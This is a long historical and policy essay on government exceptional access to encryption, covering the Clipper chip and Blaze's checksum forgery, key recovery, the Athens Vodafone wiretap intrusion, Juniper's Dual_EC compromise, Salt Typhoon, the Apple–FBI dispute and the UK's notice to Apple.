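Blaze, later the lead author of the 1996 paper on key lengths, wanted to know what stopped someone from using Skipjack without sending a working access field. After NSA staff briefed Bell Laboratories, he and a colleague, Steve Bellovin, posted a factual summary of the briefing online. The NSA then helped Blaze investigate his question by inviting him to its headquarters, giving him prototypes of a computer card that used the same escrow system for email and files, and agreeing that he could publish what he found.

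The checksum used to validate the access field was too short. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, explains that the receiving chip can test only the checksum, not the encrypted session key in the field, because it doesn't have the sender's unit key. Some obvious tricks still fail. The chip rejects a field from an earlier message because the checksum depends on the session key, and it rejects a genuine field if even one bit has been changed.

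But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. If a cheat submits 128 random bits as an access field, the chip decrypts them with the family key into another set of random bits, and the 16 bits in the checksum's place have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. The cheat doesn't need to know the family key, because he can test each guess on his own card before he sends anything. He needs 65,536 guesses on average. Blaze's card took 38 milliseconds per guess, so this would take about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would have needed less than 45 seconds.

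The receiver's card accepted the forged field and decrypted the message normally. An official who opened the field would find a valid checksum but random bits in place of the serial number and session key, and so would not know which unit key to request. The forgery did not weaken Skipjack, so a user could encrypt with the government's cipher and still prevent the government from reading the message through escrow, even when the receiver's device was unmodified.

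Ken Shirriff suggested in an online forum in January 1994 that the checksum might be vulnerable. Blaze showed that the attack worked and built it into a file encryption program that otherwise behaved just like the approved version. The attack was useless for telephone calls, because nobody would wait 42 minutes for a connection. AT&T's phone also could not test guesses, and it timed out if a valid field did not arrive quickly. If both parties were willing to cheat, they didn't need to forge a field. The sender could leave it out, and the receiver could generate one on his own card and load it back into the same card.

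*The New York Times* (1994) reported the flaw at the top of its front page in June, and Denning told the newspaper that she did not think the flaw undermined Clipper. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (1994), NIST said that government researchers had known a determined user could disable the access feature and had accepted this. It argued that such a person would find it easier to use a different product or to encrypt the message a second time. Denning and Smid added that the finished cards would pause or lock after too many false fields.

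Blaze had considered locking the cards but thought it risky, because an attacker could then disable someone's card by adding noise to the line. A longer checksum was a better remedy, but the 128-bit field was full. Including only 64 bits of the session key could make room, and the wiretapper could find the other 16 by searching for a few seconds. So the flaw was probably repairable, at least against forgers whose correspondents used normal equipment.

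NIST was right that few criminals would bother with forgery, but its reply exposed a larger problem. If a cautious criminal could choose another product, escrow would work only against people who used Clipper because it was the ordinary choice. This was William Crowell's argument about convenience, which depended on Clipper becoming very common. Even then, one expert could write a program that forged access fields, and thousands of people could install it without understanding it. Blaze gave the example of the pirated cable television decoders of the time. The most drastic remedy he discussed was to supply the cards only to trusted users, a form of vetted access, but that would have defeated the purpose of giving the public strong encryption.

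### From key escrow to key recovery

Software companies objected to the hardware requirement. Clipper needed a special chip in every device, while encryption software costs almost nothing to copy. In August 1993, NIST invited the industry to help develop key escrow in software, but admitted that this was difficult because software is easy to change. A user could remove the part that provided access. The Skipjack algorithm also could not have stayed secret for long in a program sold to millions of people.

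Many later designs therefore used public-key encryption and did not depend on a secret cipher. In some, the user's program encrypted each session key with the public key of a "recovery agent" and attached the result to the message, so the agent didn't have to store a key for every device. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems*, a catalogue of the proposals, includes one that dealt with Blaze's type of forgery. Each message began with a header that contained the session key, encrypted for the receiver, and named the escrow centres. The receiver needed the header to read the message, so a sender who filled it with random bits would prevent both the police and the receiver from reading it, unless sender and receiver had arranged another key beforehand.

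In July 1996 the White House proposed that trusted private companies, rather than government agencies, hold the keys, and it now preferred the term "key recovery". Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed key recovery as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys. Officials also offered new licences to export 56-bit products to companies that promised key recovery. Each licence lasted six months, and the company had to show progress to renew it. After two years, only products with key recovery could be exported with keys longer than 40 bits.

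An alliance to develop key recovery began with eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, and grew to more than 50. Jim Bidzos, the head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, said that some of them wanted to help and others didn't want to refuse the government outright. His company belonged to the alliance, but he attacked key recovery in *The New York Times* in September 1997.

The National Research Council had been cautious about escrow in its 1996 report. It rejected the common claim that escrowed encryption was just weak encryption, since every proposal so far gave strong protection against people without authorized access. But it recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any kind of encryption, and that policy follow the market more closely. The *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996), as the recommendations were titled online, advised the government to explore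 escrow for its own uses to learn how it might operate. This was sensible advice, because a government that tried escrow on its own messages would bear the consequences of any mistakes.

A year later, eleven cryptographers and security researchers published a more hostile assessment, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The paper examined what any system would have to do to meet the government's requirements, rather than a particular design, and found that those requirements had little in common with what users needed.

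| | What the government required | What users needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stored files and live communications | Stored files that nobody could replace |
| Speed | Keys within two hours, day or night | Rarely urgent |
| Who holds the keys | Someone independent of the user | Usually a few people in the same workplace |
| Secrecy | The user must not find out | No need to hide the recovery |

If a phone call's key fails, the callers can notice and agree on a new one, so they gain nothing from a stored copy. Keys for digital signatures never need recovery either, because the owner can cancel a lost key and get another. Storing them is harmful, because a signature can't prove who signed if someone else has the key. Yet some proposals would have stored signature keys, and some programs used the same key for signing and encryption.

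The main danger came from requiring recovery agents to protect a very valuable collection of keys for years and also hand over any one of them within two hours without the owner's knowledge. Splitting the keys or spreading them among private companies would not remove this conflict. Clipper's interim procedures were reassuring partly because they were slow, with officers opening safes and carrying disks by hand. Denning and Smid reported that the next version would send key components electronically, aiming to decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request. The faster system might also have been secure, but it would have lost much of the protection that came from people handling the keys in locked rooms.

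Abelson and colleagues judged that building safe key recovery on the scale the government wanted was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field" and could cost many billions of dollars, though they did not prove it was impossible. They did not give their own estimate of what police would lose without it, and they deliberately left the political question aside. Still, the government was asking everyone to depend on a system that nobody had built at anything like that scale, so it was reasonable to expect its supporters to show that it would work.

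### Why the government gave up

Clipper failed as a product before key escrow failed as a policy, and the reasons were different.

AT&T was the only company to make a complete product with the chip. The National Research Council reported that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure phones by early 1996, counting models without the Clipper chip. The Clipper phone cost over $1,000. The government was its only large customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze's notes on photographs of the phone. NIST had expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The yearly cost would have been more than $1,000 for each secure phone AT&T had sold, although the system also held keys for the computer cards.

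Blaze's finding cannot explain most of this, because it did not affect phone calls and the government kept promoting escrow for at least three years afterwards. Blaze thinks he may have hastened Clipper's end, but that it would have failed anyway because it made encryption expensive just as software was making it cheap. That seems right to me about the chip, but it doesn't explain why the government also gave up on key recovery, which could run in software.

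*Correction: the sentence beginning "That seems right" should read: "His explanation fits the chip's poor sales."*

Jarvis and Martin tried to find out by interviewing 11 people from government, industry and campaign groups in 2021. They concluded that the decisive factor was industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government could get the keys. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning, who had supported Clipper, thought industry perhaps played the largest part. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that the plan could not work if companies didn't want it to.

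Key recovery depended on other governments adopting it, because customers could otherwise buy encryption from countries that hadn't. France supported the American proposals, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow. The European Commission rejected it that October, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet.

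The industry's argument could be politically decisive without anyone knowing how many sales were at stake, and nobody seems to have tested it very carefully. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when the government launched Clipper, said that sellers could have escrowed the keys for a product sold in Turkey there, under Turkish courts. Companies did not want to try this, and, as Baker put it, "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". His solution would have met one objection, but it would also have given every participating government a way to read its citizens' messages.

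Public opposition is harder to separate from this than Jarvis and Martin suggest. When NIST asked for comments on the escrow standard, it heard from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. EFF had collected 225 of those comments, so the responses are better evidence of an organized campaign than of what most Americans thought. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, told Jarvis and Martin that opposition on privacy grounds and the court rulings on source code defeated the policy. He did not think industry had much influence. McConnell, who was closer to the decision, said the court cases never came up in the policy papers sent to the president. Baker's account seems the most plausible. He thought privacy groups could not have won alone but were formidable when Silicon Valley joined them. Foreign customers' reluctance also reflected distrust, since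 they didn't want the US government to have their keys.

Jarvis and Martin also give technical criticism too little credit. They say the NSA trusted Blaze with a prototype card after his work, and they take this as a sign that the work did the policy little damage. But Blaze used that card to find the flaw. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which coordinated the 1997 study, said the study stopped officials from simply asking people to trust that they knew what they were doing. He has an interest in saying so, and no official in the interviews called technical criticism decisive. The criticism probably mattered most by making the commercial objection respectable, because companies could say that key recovery would make their products less secure as well as harder to sell.

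A simpler reason officials could give way is that encryption was not yet hindering many investigations. Denning recalled that the FBI, despite its warnings, "was not having all that much trouble" with it. Even in 2010, a decade after the government relaxed the export rules, Blaze notes that investigators met encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He thinks this was because police could usually find the unencrypted message or its key on a computer somewhere. Baker said in 2021 that the NSA had been right all along and that the harm from mass-market encryption was only beginning to appear. The 2010 figures don't refute him, because they predate default encryption on smartphones.

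## Official access systems taken over by intruders

Opponents of key escrow predicted that others would eventually use access built for one government. Clipper had too few users to test the prediction. In three later cases, intruders took over wiretap functions in Greek telephone exchanges, changed a constant in encryption equipment made by the US company Juniper, and reached the wiretap systems of US telephone carriers. Juniper's equipment relied on a random-number generator that the NSA designed and may have weakened on purpose. None of these cases involved a database of escrowed keys, so they bear on escrow only by analogy.

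### Athens, 2004 to 2005

Telephone companies need a way to copy calls to the police when a court orders it. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs what happened to this system at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, mainly from the records of a parliamentary inquiry. Vodafone's exchanges came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, which divided the job between two programs. One sat in the exchange and copied calls to a police line. The other let staff enter court orders and let auditors compare those orders with the taps actually running. Vodafone had not bought the second program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 had installed the first one anyway. Its exchanges could therefore tap calls, but its staff lacked the normal means of noticing an unauthorized tap.

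In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three Vodafone exchanges. The software used Ericsson's copying program to send copies of calls on about 100 phones to "shadow" mobile phones, where the intruders could listen. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Vodafone encrypted calls only on the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station, so the exchanges handled them unencrypted. Nobody has found recordings, and it is unclear how many calls the intruders heard.

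The intruders were very skilled. They wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code and altered 29 of the exchange software's roughly 1,760 modules while the exchanges kept running. Their software stored the tapped numbers in a part of memory hidden from the rest of the exchange and left its own activity out of the list of running programs. Typing a harmless command followed by six spaces made the exchange stop logging, switch off the alarm that would have reported this, and accept wiretap commands.

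The intrusion was discovered because the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005, and the update stopped some text messages from getting through. The exchange reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into them. Ericsson's investigators searched the exchange's routine backup copies and found the tapped numbers, then the intruders' software.

Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March, and four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered it removed. Prevelakis and Spinellis think that shutting it down warned the intruders before anyone could trace the shadow phones. But in their timeline, the phones made no calls after 4 March, so the warning may have come earlier. Much of the other evidence was soon lost too, because the exchanges kept activity logs for only five days, a later upgrade wiped the access logs, and Vodafone destroyed the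 visitors' books under its normal schedule. In 2007 investigators still did not know who was responsible or whether an insider had helped. Theories ranged from a Greek contractor that wrote much of Ericsson's exchange software to an American intelligence agency.

Athens fits the opponents' prediction best of the three cases. Somebody turned a function meant for the Greek police against the Greek government. It is less certain how much the intruders depended on that function, since people who could rewrite a running exchange might also have been able to write a program to copy calls. But writing their own program would have given them more code to hide and more chances of a fault like the one that exposed them.

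Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, discussed the affair in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007). Spinellis writes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze and Steve Bellovin concluded that built-in wiretap functions attract abuse. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure, and Spinellis agreed that both had been badly lacking.

### Juniper's random-number generator

Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys. Computers are bad at producing true randomness, so a program usually expands a small secret number, called the generator's state, into a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later numbers, including the keys.

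Dual_EC is a generator of this kind, which NIST published as a standard in 2006. It works with points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times. This is easy to do, but there was no known practical way to work back from the result to the number. Dual_EC has two public points, *P* and *Q*, and a secret state, *s*. It repeats two steps:

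1. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the result.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the result to set the new state.

If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they can multiply the output, *sQ*, by *d* to get the generator's new state, because *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. From that state they can compute all its later output.

The trick also works with ordinary numbers. If *Q* is 5, *d* is 3 and *P* is 15, a generator with state 7 outputs 35 (7 × 5) and moves to state 105 (7 × 15). Somebody who knows *d* can triple the output to get the same 105. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find *d* by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve only someone who had created one point from the other would know it. Dual_EC also withholds two of the 32 bytes in each result, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do easily.

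The NSA designed Dual_EC and championed it before NIST standardized it, the trade publication CIO reported. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the attack. They showed that a designer could have kept such a *d*, but not that the NSA had one. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, drawing on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the agency had deliberately made the standard vulnerable. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. The suspicion is well founded, but it concerns the *Q* in NIST's standard, and Juniper used a different *Q*.

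Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, reverse-engineered Juniper's software to work out what had happened. A later version of the study, *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, traces the problem to 2008, when Juniper added Dual_EC to the software of its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between a company's offices or between remote staff and the office. Juniper said that Dual_EC's output only fed a second generator, which would have made the attack impossible, but because of a programming error the second generator never ran.

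In the same release, Juniper lengthened the random number that a NetScreen device sends unencrypted at the start of each connection. It went from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs at least 26. From then on, anyone who knew the *d* for Juniper's *Q* could have read that number, recovered the generator's state and worked out the keys for many connections. Juniper has never explained how it chose its *Q*, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew the matching *d*.

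In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* with a different point. The only other change needed was to the expected answer in a self-test. Juniper then shipped the intruder's point in official releases for more than three years, until it announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code. The US government was among the users. Customers could not have noticed the change, because the generator's output looked just as random as before. If somebody had held the *d* for Juniper's original point, the swap transferred their access to the intruder.

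The researchers confirmed that the attack was practical by buying a NetScreen device, installing a *Q* of their own and decrypting three test connections. They found no evidence of what the intruder had decrypted. Juniper's first repair merely restored its old *Q*, and the company promised to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the research.

The Juniper case adds another risk to the older argument against escrow, which was mostly about thieves stealing the official keys. The intruder didn't need to steal a key, because replacing one constant made the equipment work with a new key. *Where Did I Leave My Keys* argues that adding secret access to a product that has none usually takes much larger changes, which reviewers are more likely to catch.

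That is probably true in general, but besides the constant, Juniper's reviewers missed a hidden password, unrelated to Dual_EC, that gave full control of the devices. Somebody had added it by April 2013, and Juniper found it only in 2015. An intruder who can edit a company's source code is dangerous whether or not the product has built-in access, but Dual_EC made the intruder's job easier and the result harder to detect.

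### Salt Typhoon and the advice to encrypt

In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The group entered at least nine, including Verizon and AT&T, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, said in a joint statement that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, copied information about court-ordered surveillance, and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

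The intruders also reached the systems carriers use to execute wiretap orders, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026). The people whose calls they targeted included Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then campaigning for the White House. The FBI and CISA did not say whether the intruders listened through the wiretap systems or elsewhere in the networks.

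The official findings do not establish that a wiretap requirement let China in, though people often cite Salt Typhoon as proof that it did. Fortune (2024) reported that the FBI had thought the group might be after foreign-intelligence surveillance, but that by December officials believed it wanted broad access to Americans' information. In August 2025 US and allied agencies published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, which describes intruders concentrating on the large routers that carry telephone companies' traffic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) added that they often altered routers to keep long-term access.

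The campaign was also much wider than the first reports suggested. According to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025), the FBI said it had targeted more than 200 American companies and 80 countries. The NSA (2025) cautioned that the activity described in the August advisory only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon.

A congressional investigation in August 2026 found another possible foothold, which also has little to do with wiretap systems. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal efforts to push them out. One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

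A foreign intelligence service reached American wiretap systems and took information about court orders, which is what opponents of built-in access had feared. But the intruders were already deep inside the carriers' networks. They could probably have stolen the call records, and perhaps many of the calls, even if the wiretap systems had not existed.

The government's advice to the public reflected how far the intruders had got into the networks, and in December 2024 officials still did not know whether they had been removed. In an alert that month, CISA (2024) told senior officials and politicians to assume that everything they sent from a mobile device was at risk of interception. CISA wrote its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) for them but said it applied to everyone. The law firm Cooley (2025) notes that the guidance's first general recommendation was to "use only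 end-to-end encrypted communications", with Signal as an example. Two weeks earlier, other guidance had urged network engineers to encrypt traffic end to end wherever possible.

Encryption that stops an intruder in a carrier's network from reading communications also stops police with a wiretap order, and officials had been complaining about that since 2014.

### The case for better-guarded systems

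Supporters of built-in access can answer that these systems were badly run. Vodafone lacked the auditing program and kept its logs for less than a week. Juniper shipped a protection that never worked, and the laboratory that certified the product missed the error. American carriers had been vulnerable for years. Gallagher writes that a report commissioned by CISA in June 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in their networks, and that CISA kept the report from the public for four years. It was released in November 2026, after a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group.

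Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing the report earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards that could have prevented the Salt Typhoon intrusions. He may be too confident, because former officials told Gallagher that the intruders used one of the weaknesses described in the report, in an old signalling protocol called SS7, for early reconnaissance but not to get in.

The answer is partly convincing. Clipper's keys were split between two agencies and locked in safes, and these three cases don't show that an intruder could have reached them. The cases are also a biased sample, since wiretap functions are common in telephone networks and the ones that work as intended don't make the news. But neither do takeovers that nobody discovers. The Athens takeover was discovered because some text messages weren't delivered, and the change at Juniper lasted more than three years.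 Copying a key, a surveillance record or an AI model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

In February 2026, the FBI found suspicious activity on one of its own surveillance systems. According to an FBI notice to Congress obtained by the Associated Press (2026), the system held records of whom surveillance targets had called and who had called them, as well as personal details of people under investigation. The intruders got in through the infrastructure of an internet provider's supplier. Nextgov/FCW reported that they had exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. A former Dutch police official told the publication that a foreign intelligence service could use such data to learn which of its agents to "cut ties with, or bring back". The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". Press reports linked it to China, but Nextgov/FCW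 could not confirm this.

The breach is evidence against assuming that records are safe because the FBI holds them. It is weaker evidence about the best protection a government can provide, because the system was unclassified and did not hold the content of calls. More recent intrusions may provide stronger evidence. On 4 December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent intrusions into government systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that the hackers used an advanced AI hacking tool. It is not yet clear what they took, or whether they reached anything as well protected as an escrow database would need to be.

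*Where Did I Leave My Keys* argues that anyone proposing a new access system should have to show that intruders could not subvert it as they subverted Juniper's. No system could meet that standard if it were taken literally. A more reasonable standard would be a long record of use at roughly the scale police want, with outside experts regularly trying to steal the keys and alter the software. The operator would have to publish the results and report every breach, or a clean record would mean little. Prevelakis and Spinellis also recommend monitoring the system from a separate computer, so that intruders who control it can't edit the evidence.

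## Demands for access to encrypted phones and messages since 2014

Until 2014, police with a warrant could send a locked iPhone to Apple, which would copy much of its contents without the passcode. That September Apple released iOS 8, an iPhone operating system that protected almost all the data with the passcode, and announced that it could no longer copy this data for police. Google said that new Android phones would also encrypt data by default, although many manufacturers took another year or more to follow. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016, when about a billion people used it.

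These people did not have to look for encryption, or even know that they had it. In the 1990s William Crowell of the NSA had counted on people's preference for convenience, but that preference now worked against the police. In October 2014 James Comey, the FBI's director, warned that investigators were increasingly unable to carry out court orders, and he asked for a "front door" into encrypted products.

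### Apple and the FBI

The key that encrypts an iPhone's data depends on the passcode and on a secret number built into the phone's processor. Apple keeps no record of this number and designed the processor so that nobody can extract it. An attacker therefore has to try passcodes on the phone itself rather than on a faster machine, and each try takes about 80 milliseconds.

| Passcode | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
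|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 22 hours |
| 6 lower-case letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5½ years |

A six-digit passcode is about as hard to guess as a 20-bit key, so the phone makes the user wait after several wrong guesses and, if the owner has chosen this setting, destroys its encryption key after ten.

In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to remove these limits from one phone. San Bernardino County in California owned the phone, which its employee Syed Rizwan Farook had used. Farook and his wife had killed 14 people the previous December, and police had shot them both dead. The county agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode.

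On 16 February a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the delays and the ten-guess limit and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple had no key to Farook's data, but the FBI needed its help because an iPhone runs only operating software that carries Apple's digital signature.

The order allowed Apple to keep the program on its own premises and make it work only on Farook's phone. Editing a stolen copy to work on another phone would have invalidated Apple's signature. The FBI therefore had fairly good grounds for denying that it wanted a master key.

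Apple estimated that complying with the request would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, which was not a heavy burden for the company. Its better objection was that more requests would follow. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said that his office had 175 Apple devices it could not open. If Apple had to comply every time, it would need permanent staff to write and sign weakened software, and other governments could demand the same service. Apple also cited the rulings that source code is speech and argued that a court could not compel it to write any.

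Judge Pym never ruled on these objections. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because somebody had offered it another way to unlock the phone. A week later it announced that it had opened the phone, and it dropped the case. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said that opening it had cost $900,000. In a Brooklyn drug case, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, had already refused a similar request. Both requests relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets judges issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. Orenstein held that the act did not authorize the order the government wanted, but his decision did not bind other courts.

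The FBI had told the court that it could not get into the phone without Apple. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that officials had not lied about this but had not asked everyone in the FBI who might have helped. The head of one technical unit began contacting outside suppliers only shortly before the FBI went to court, and one supplier had already nearly finished a method for unlocking it.

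The FBI also had to correct its count of locked phones. It had reported being unable to open 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI blamed programming errors that made it count some phones more than once across three databases. Even 1,000 locked phones could stall many investigations, but officials had campaigned on a figure roughly four to eight times the likely number.

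A later case better supports the officials' argument. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI took more than four months to open his two iPhones, again without Apple's help in unlocking them. It found that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen for years. The evidence was important, and the delay could have given his contacts time to disappear.

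Police can buy a way into a locked phone, as the FBI did in 2016, without anyone deliberately weakening every phone. But this works only while someone can find a flaw, and police who want to reuse it have a reason not to tell the manufacturer.

### Keys held by the maker

In July 2015, the eleven researchers who wrote the 1997 key-recovery study published *Keys Under Doormats* with four others. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that exceptional access had become more dangerous since the 1990s, partly because encryption had improved (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Modern messaging apps keep making new keys and deleting old ones, so someone who steals today's keys can't decrypt messages recorded last year. An access system that covers old messages has to keep something that can decrypt them. It also adds complexity, a common source of security flaws, and brings back the valuable store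 of keys that the 1997 study had warned about. A company that sells in many countries would also have to decide which governments' orders to obey.

They complained that officials were demanding access without offering a design that anyone could test. This was fair in 2015, but supporters of access later produced several. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed one for phones called Clear:

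1. When the owner sets a passcode, the phone encrypts a copy of it with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result.
2. Police who have the phone and a warrant read the encrypted passcode off it and send it to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer decrypts the passcode with a private key that it keeps in a vault, and returns it.
4. The police unlock the phone, which permanently stops working as a phone so that nobody can alter the evidence.

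Clear avoids some of Clipper's faults. Police need the phone in their hands to use it, so nobody can use it to listen from a distance, and an owner who gets the phone back will know what happened. But Clear gives the manufacturer the power to open every phone it makes, and some of that power to any government that can compel the manufacturer. If the private key leaked, a thief with the key could open any stolen phone of that make.

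Ozzie answered that companies already protect an equally dangerous secret, the key they use to sign software. His critics replied that a company signs software fairly rarely but would have to use the access key thousands of times a year for police forces in many places. That would involve more staff and give impostors more chances to send a false request. The computer scientist Eran Tromer also found an attack on the design itself. A criminal builds a fake phone that displays the encrypted passcode from a victim's phone, then lets the police seize it. The police obtain the passcode and type it into the fake phone, which sends it to the criminal. A revised design might stop this attack, but Blaze had found his flaw in Clipper only after experts had reviewed the cipher.

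Vance argued that Apple could open locked iPhones before 2014 and that he knew of no evidence this had harmed its customers. That counts in favour of letting phone makers keep such access, although older iPhones were also easier for other people to break into.

### The UK notice to Apple

By default, Apple still holds the keys to most of what its customers store in iCloud, its online storage service. It keeps them in its data centres, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to their backups, photos, notes and most other data only on their own devices. Apple then can't decrypt that data for the police, or for customers who lose every way into their accounts.

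In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had sent Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The civil liberties group Liberty (2026) describes such notices as secret orders that compel a company to change its services so that the government can use its surveillance powers. A company that receives one is not allowed to say so.

Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain that February. In a statement quoted by The Record, it said it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. Apple has told existing British users they will have to turn the option off to keep using their iCloud accounts, but by late November 2026 it had apparently not set a deadline. Users outside Britain can still use it.

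Apple thus avoided building a new means of access by returning British users to a system in which it could already read their backups. The government can get a suspect's backup from Apple with a warrant, as it could before the option existed. British users also lose protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's data centres or bribes an employee there. Default iCloud phone backups can also include the key to a user's stored messages, so Apple may be able to read conversations that were end-to-end encrypted when they were sent.

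Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, said the British order could undermine Americans' privacy, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about with China (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Britain reportedly withdrew the notice and issued a second one that covered only British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple went back to court over the narrower demand in August 2026.

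Most of the litigation so far has been about secrecy. Apple took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025), which hears complaints about surveillance, and the government asked to keep the whole case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, and on 19 November 2026 it confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that the judges rejected the claim that even this confirmation would harm national security. They pointed to public comments by American politicians and to British press reports that cited government sources. They inferred that the government had authorized some of the briefings behind those reports, which made its insistence on secrecy hard to defend.

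The tribunal has not published the notice or decided whether it is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act may not allow the government to regulate the security a company offers, and that the notice may interfere with privacy more than its purpose requires. If Apple loses on the first point, the government may be able to stop companies from offering British customers products to which only the customer has the key.

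A government spokesperson told The Record that Apple had been helping the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson compared reading an account with searching a home or a parcel on a judge's authority. The comparison is fair for the suspect named in the warrant. But unlike a warrant to search one house, the notice also affects people who aren't suspects, because Apple must keep the ability to read their accounts too.

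### A hidden participant in the chat

A maker's key can open stored data, but police often want messages as people send them. In November 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical officials at Britain's intelligence and cybersecurity agency GCHQ, suggested a way to get these messages without breaking the cipher. Their essay, *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, proposed that a messaging company silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation.

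The method uses the company's directory of public keys. Before sending a message, the sender's app asks the directory for the recipient's public keys. A recipient with a phone and a laptop may have two, and the app encrypts the message for each. Under a warrant, the company would add a police key. The app would then encrypt a copy of each new message for the police, without showing the users that anybody had joined.

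Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires. They wanted access to be targeted and did not expect it to work every time. Their design fits those aims, since the police would get only the new messages of the people named in a warrant and would hold no key to anyone else's. As Martin notes, they also expected the details of any access scheme to become public, and did not think criminals would simply change services then. They argued for openness about how such powers work, which is hard to reconcile with Britain's later secrecy over the notice to Apple.

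The company would be able to add a listener to any conversation it carries, and governments could order it to do so. An intruder who took over the directory could also add listeners, much as the intruders in Athens used the police's call-copying program. The intruder would not get old messages, but users would have no warning, because the company would have changed its app to hide extra participants.

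In May 2019, 47 companies, organizations and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, objected that the plan would make apps mislead users about who was in a conversation. Levy replied that the idea was only a starting point for discussion. The plan has since become harder to carry out because WhatsApp and Apple have introduced automatic checks that can reveal a false key in the directory. A company would have to defeat its own checks to add a hidden participant.

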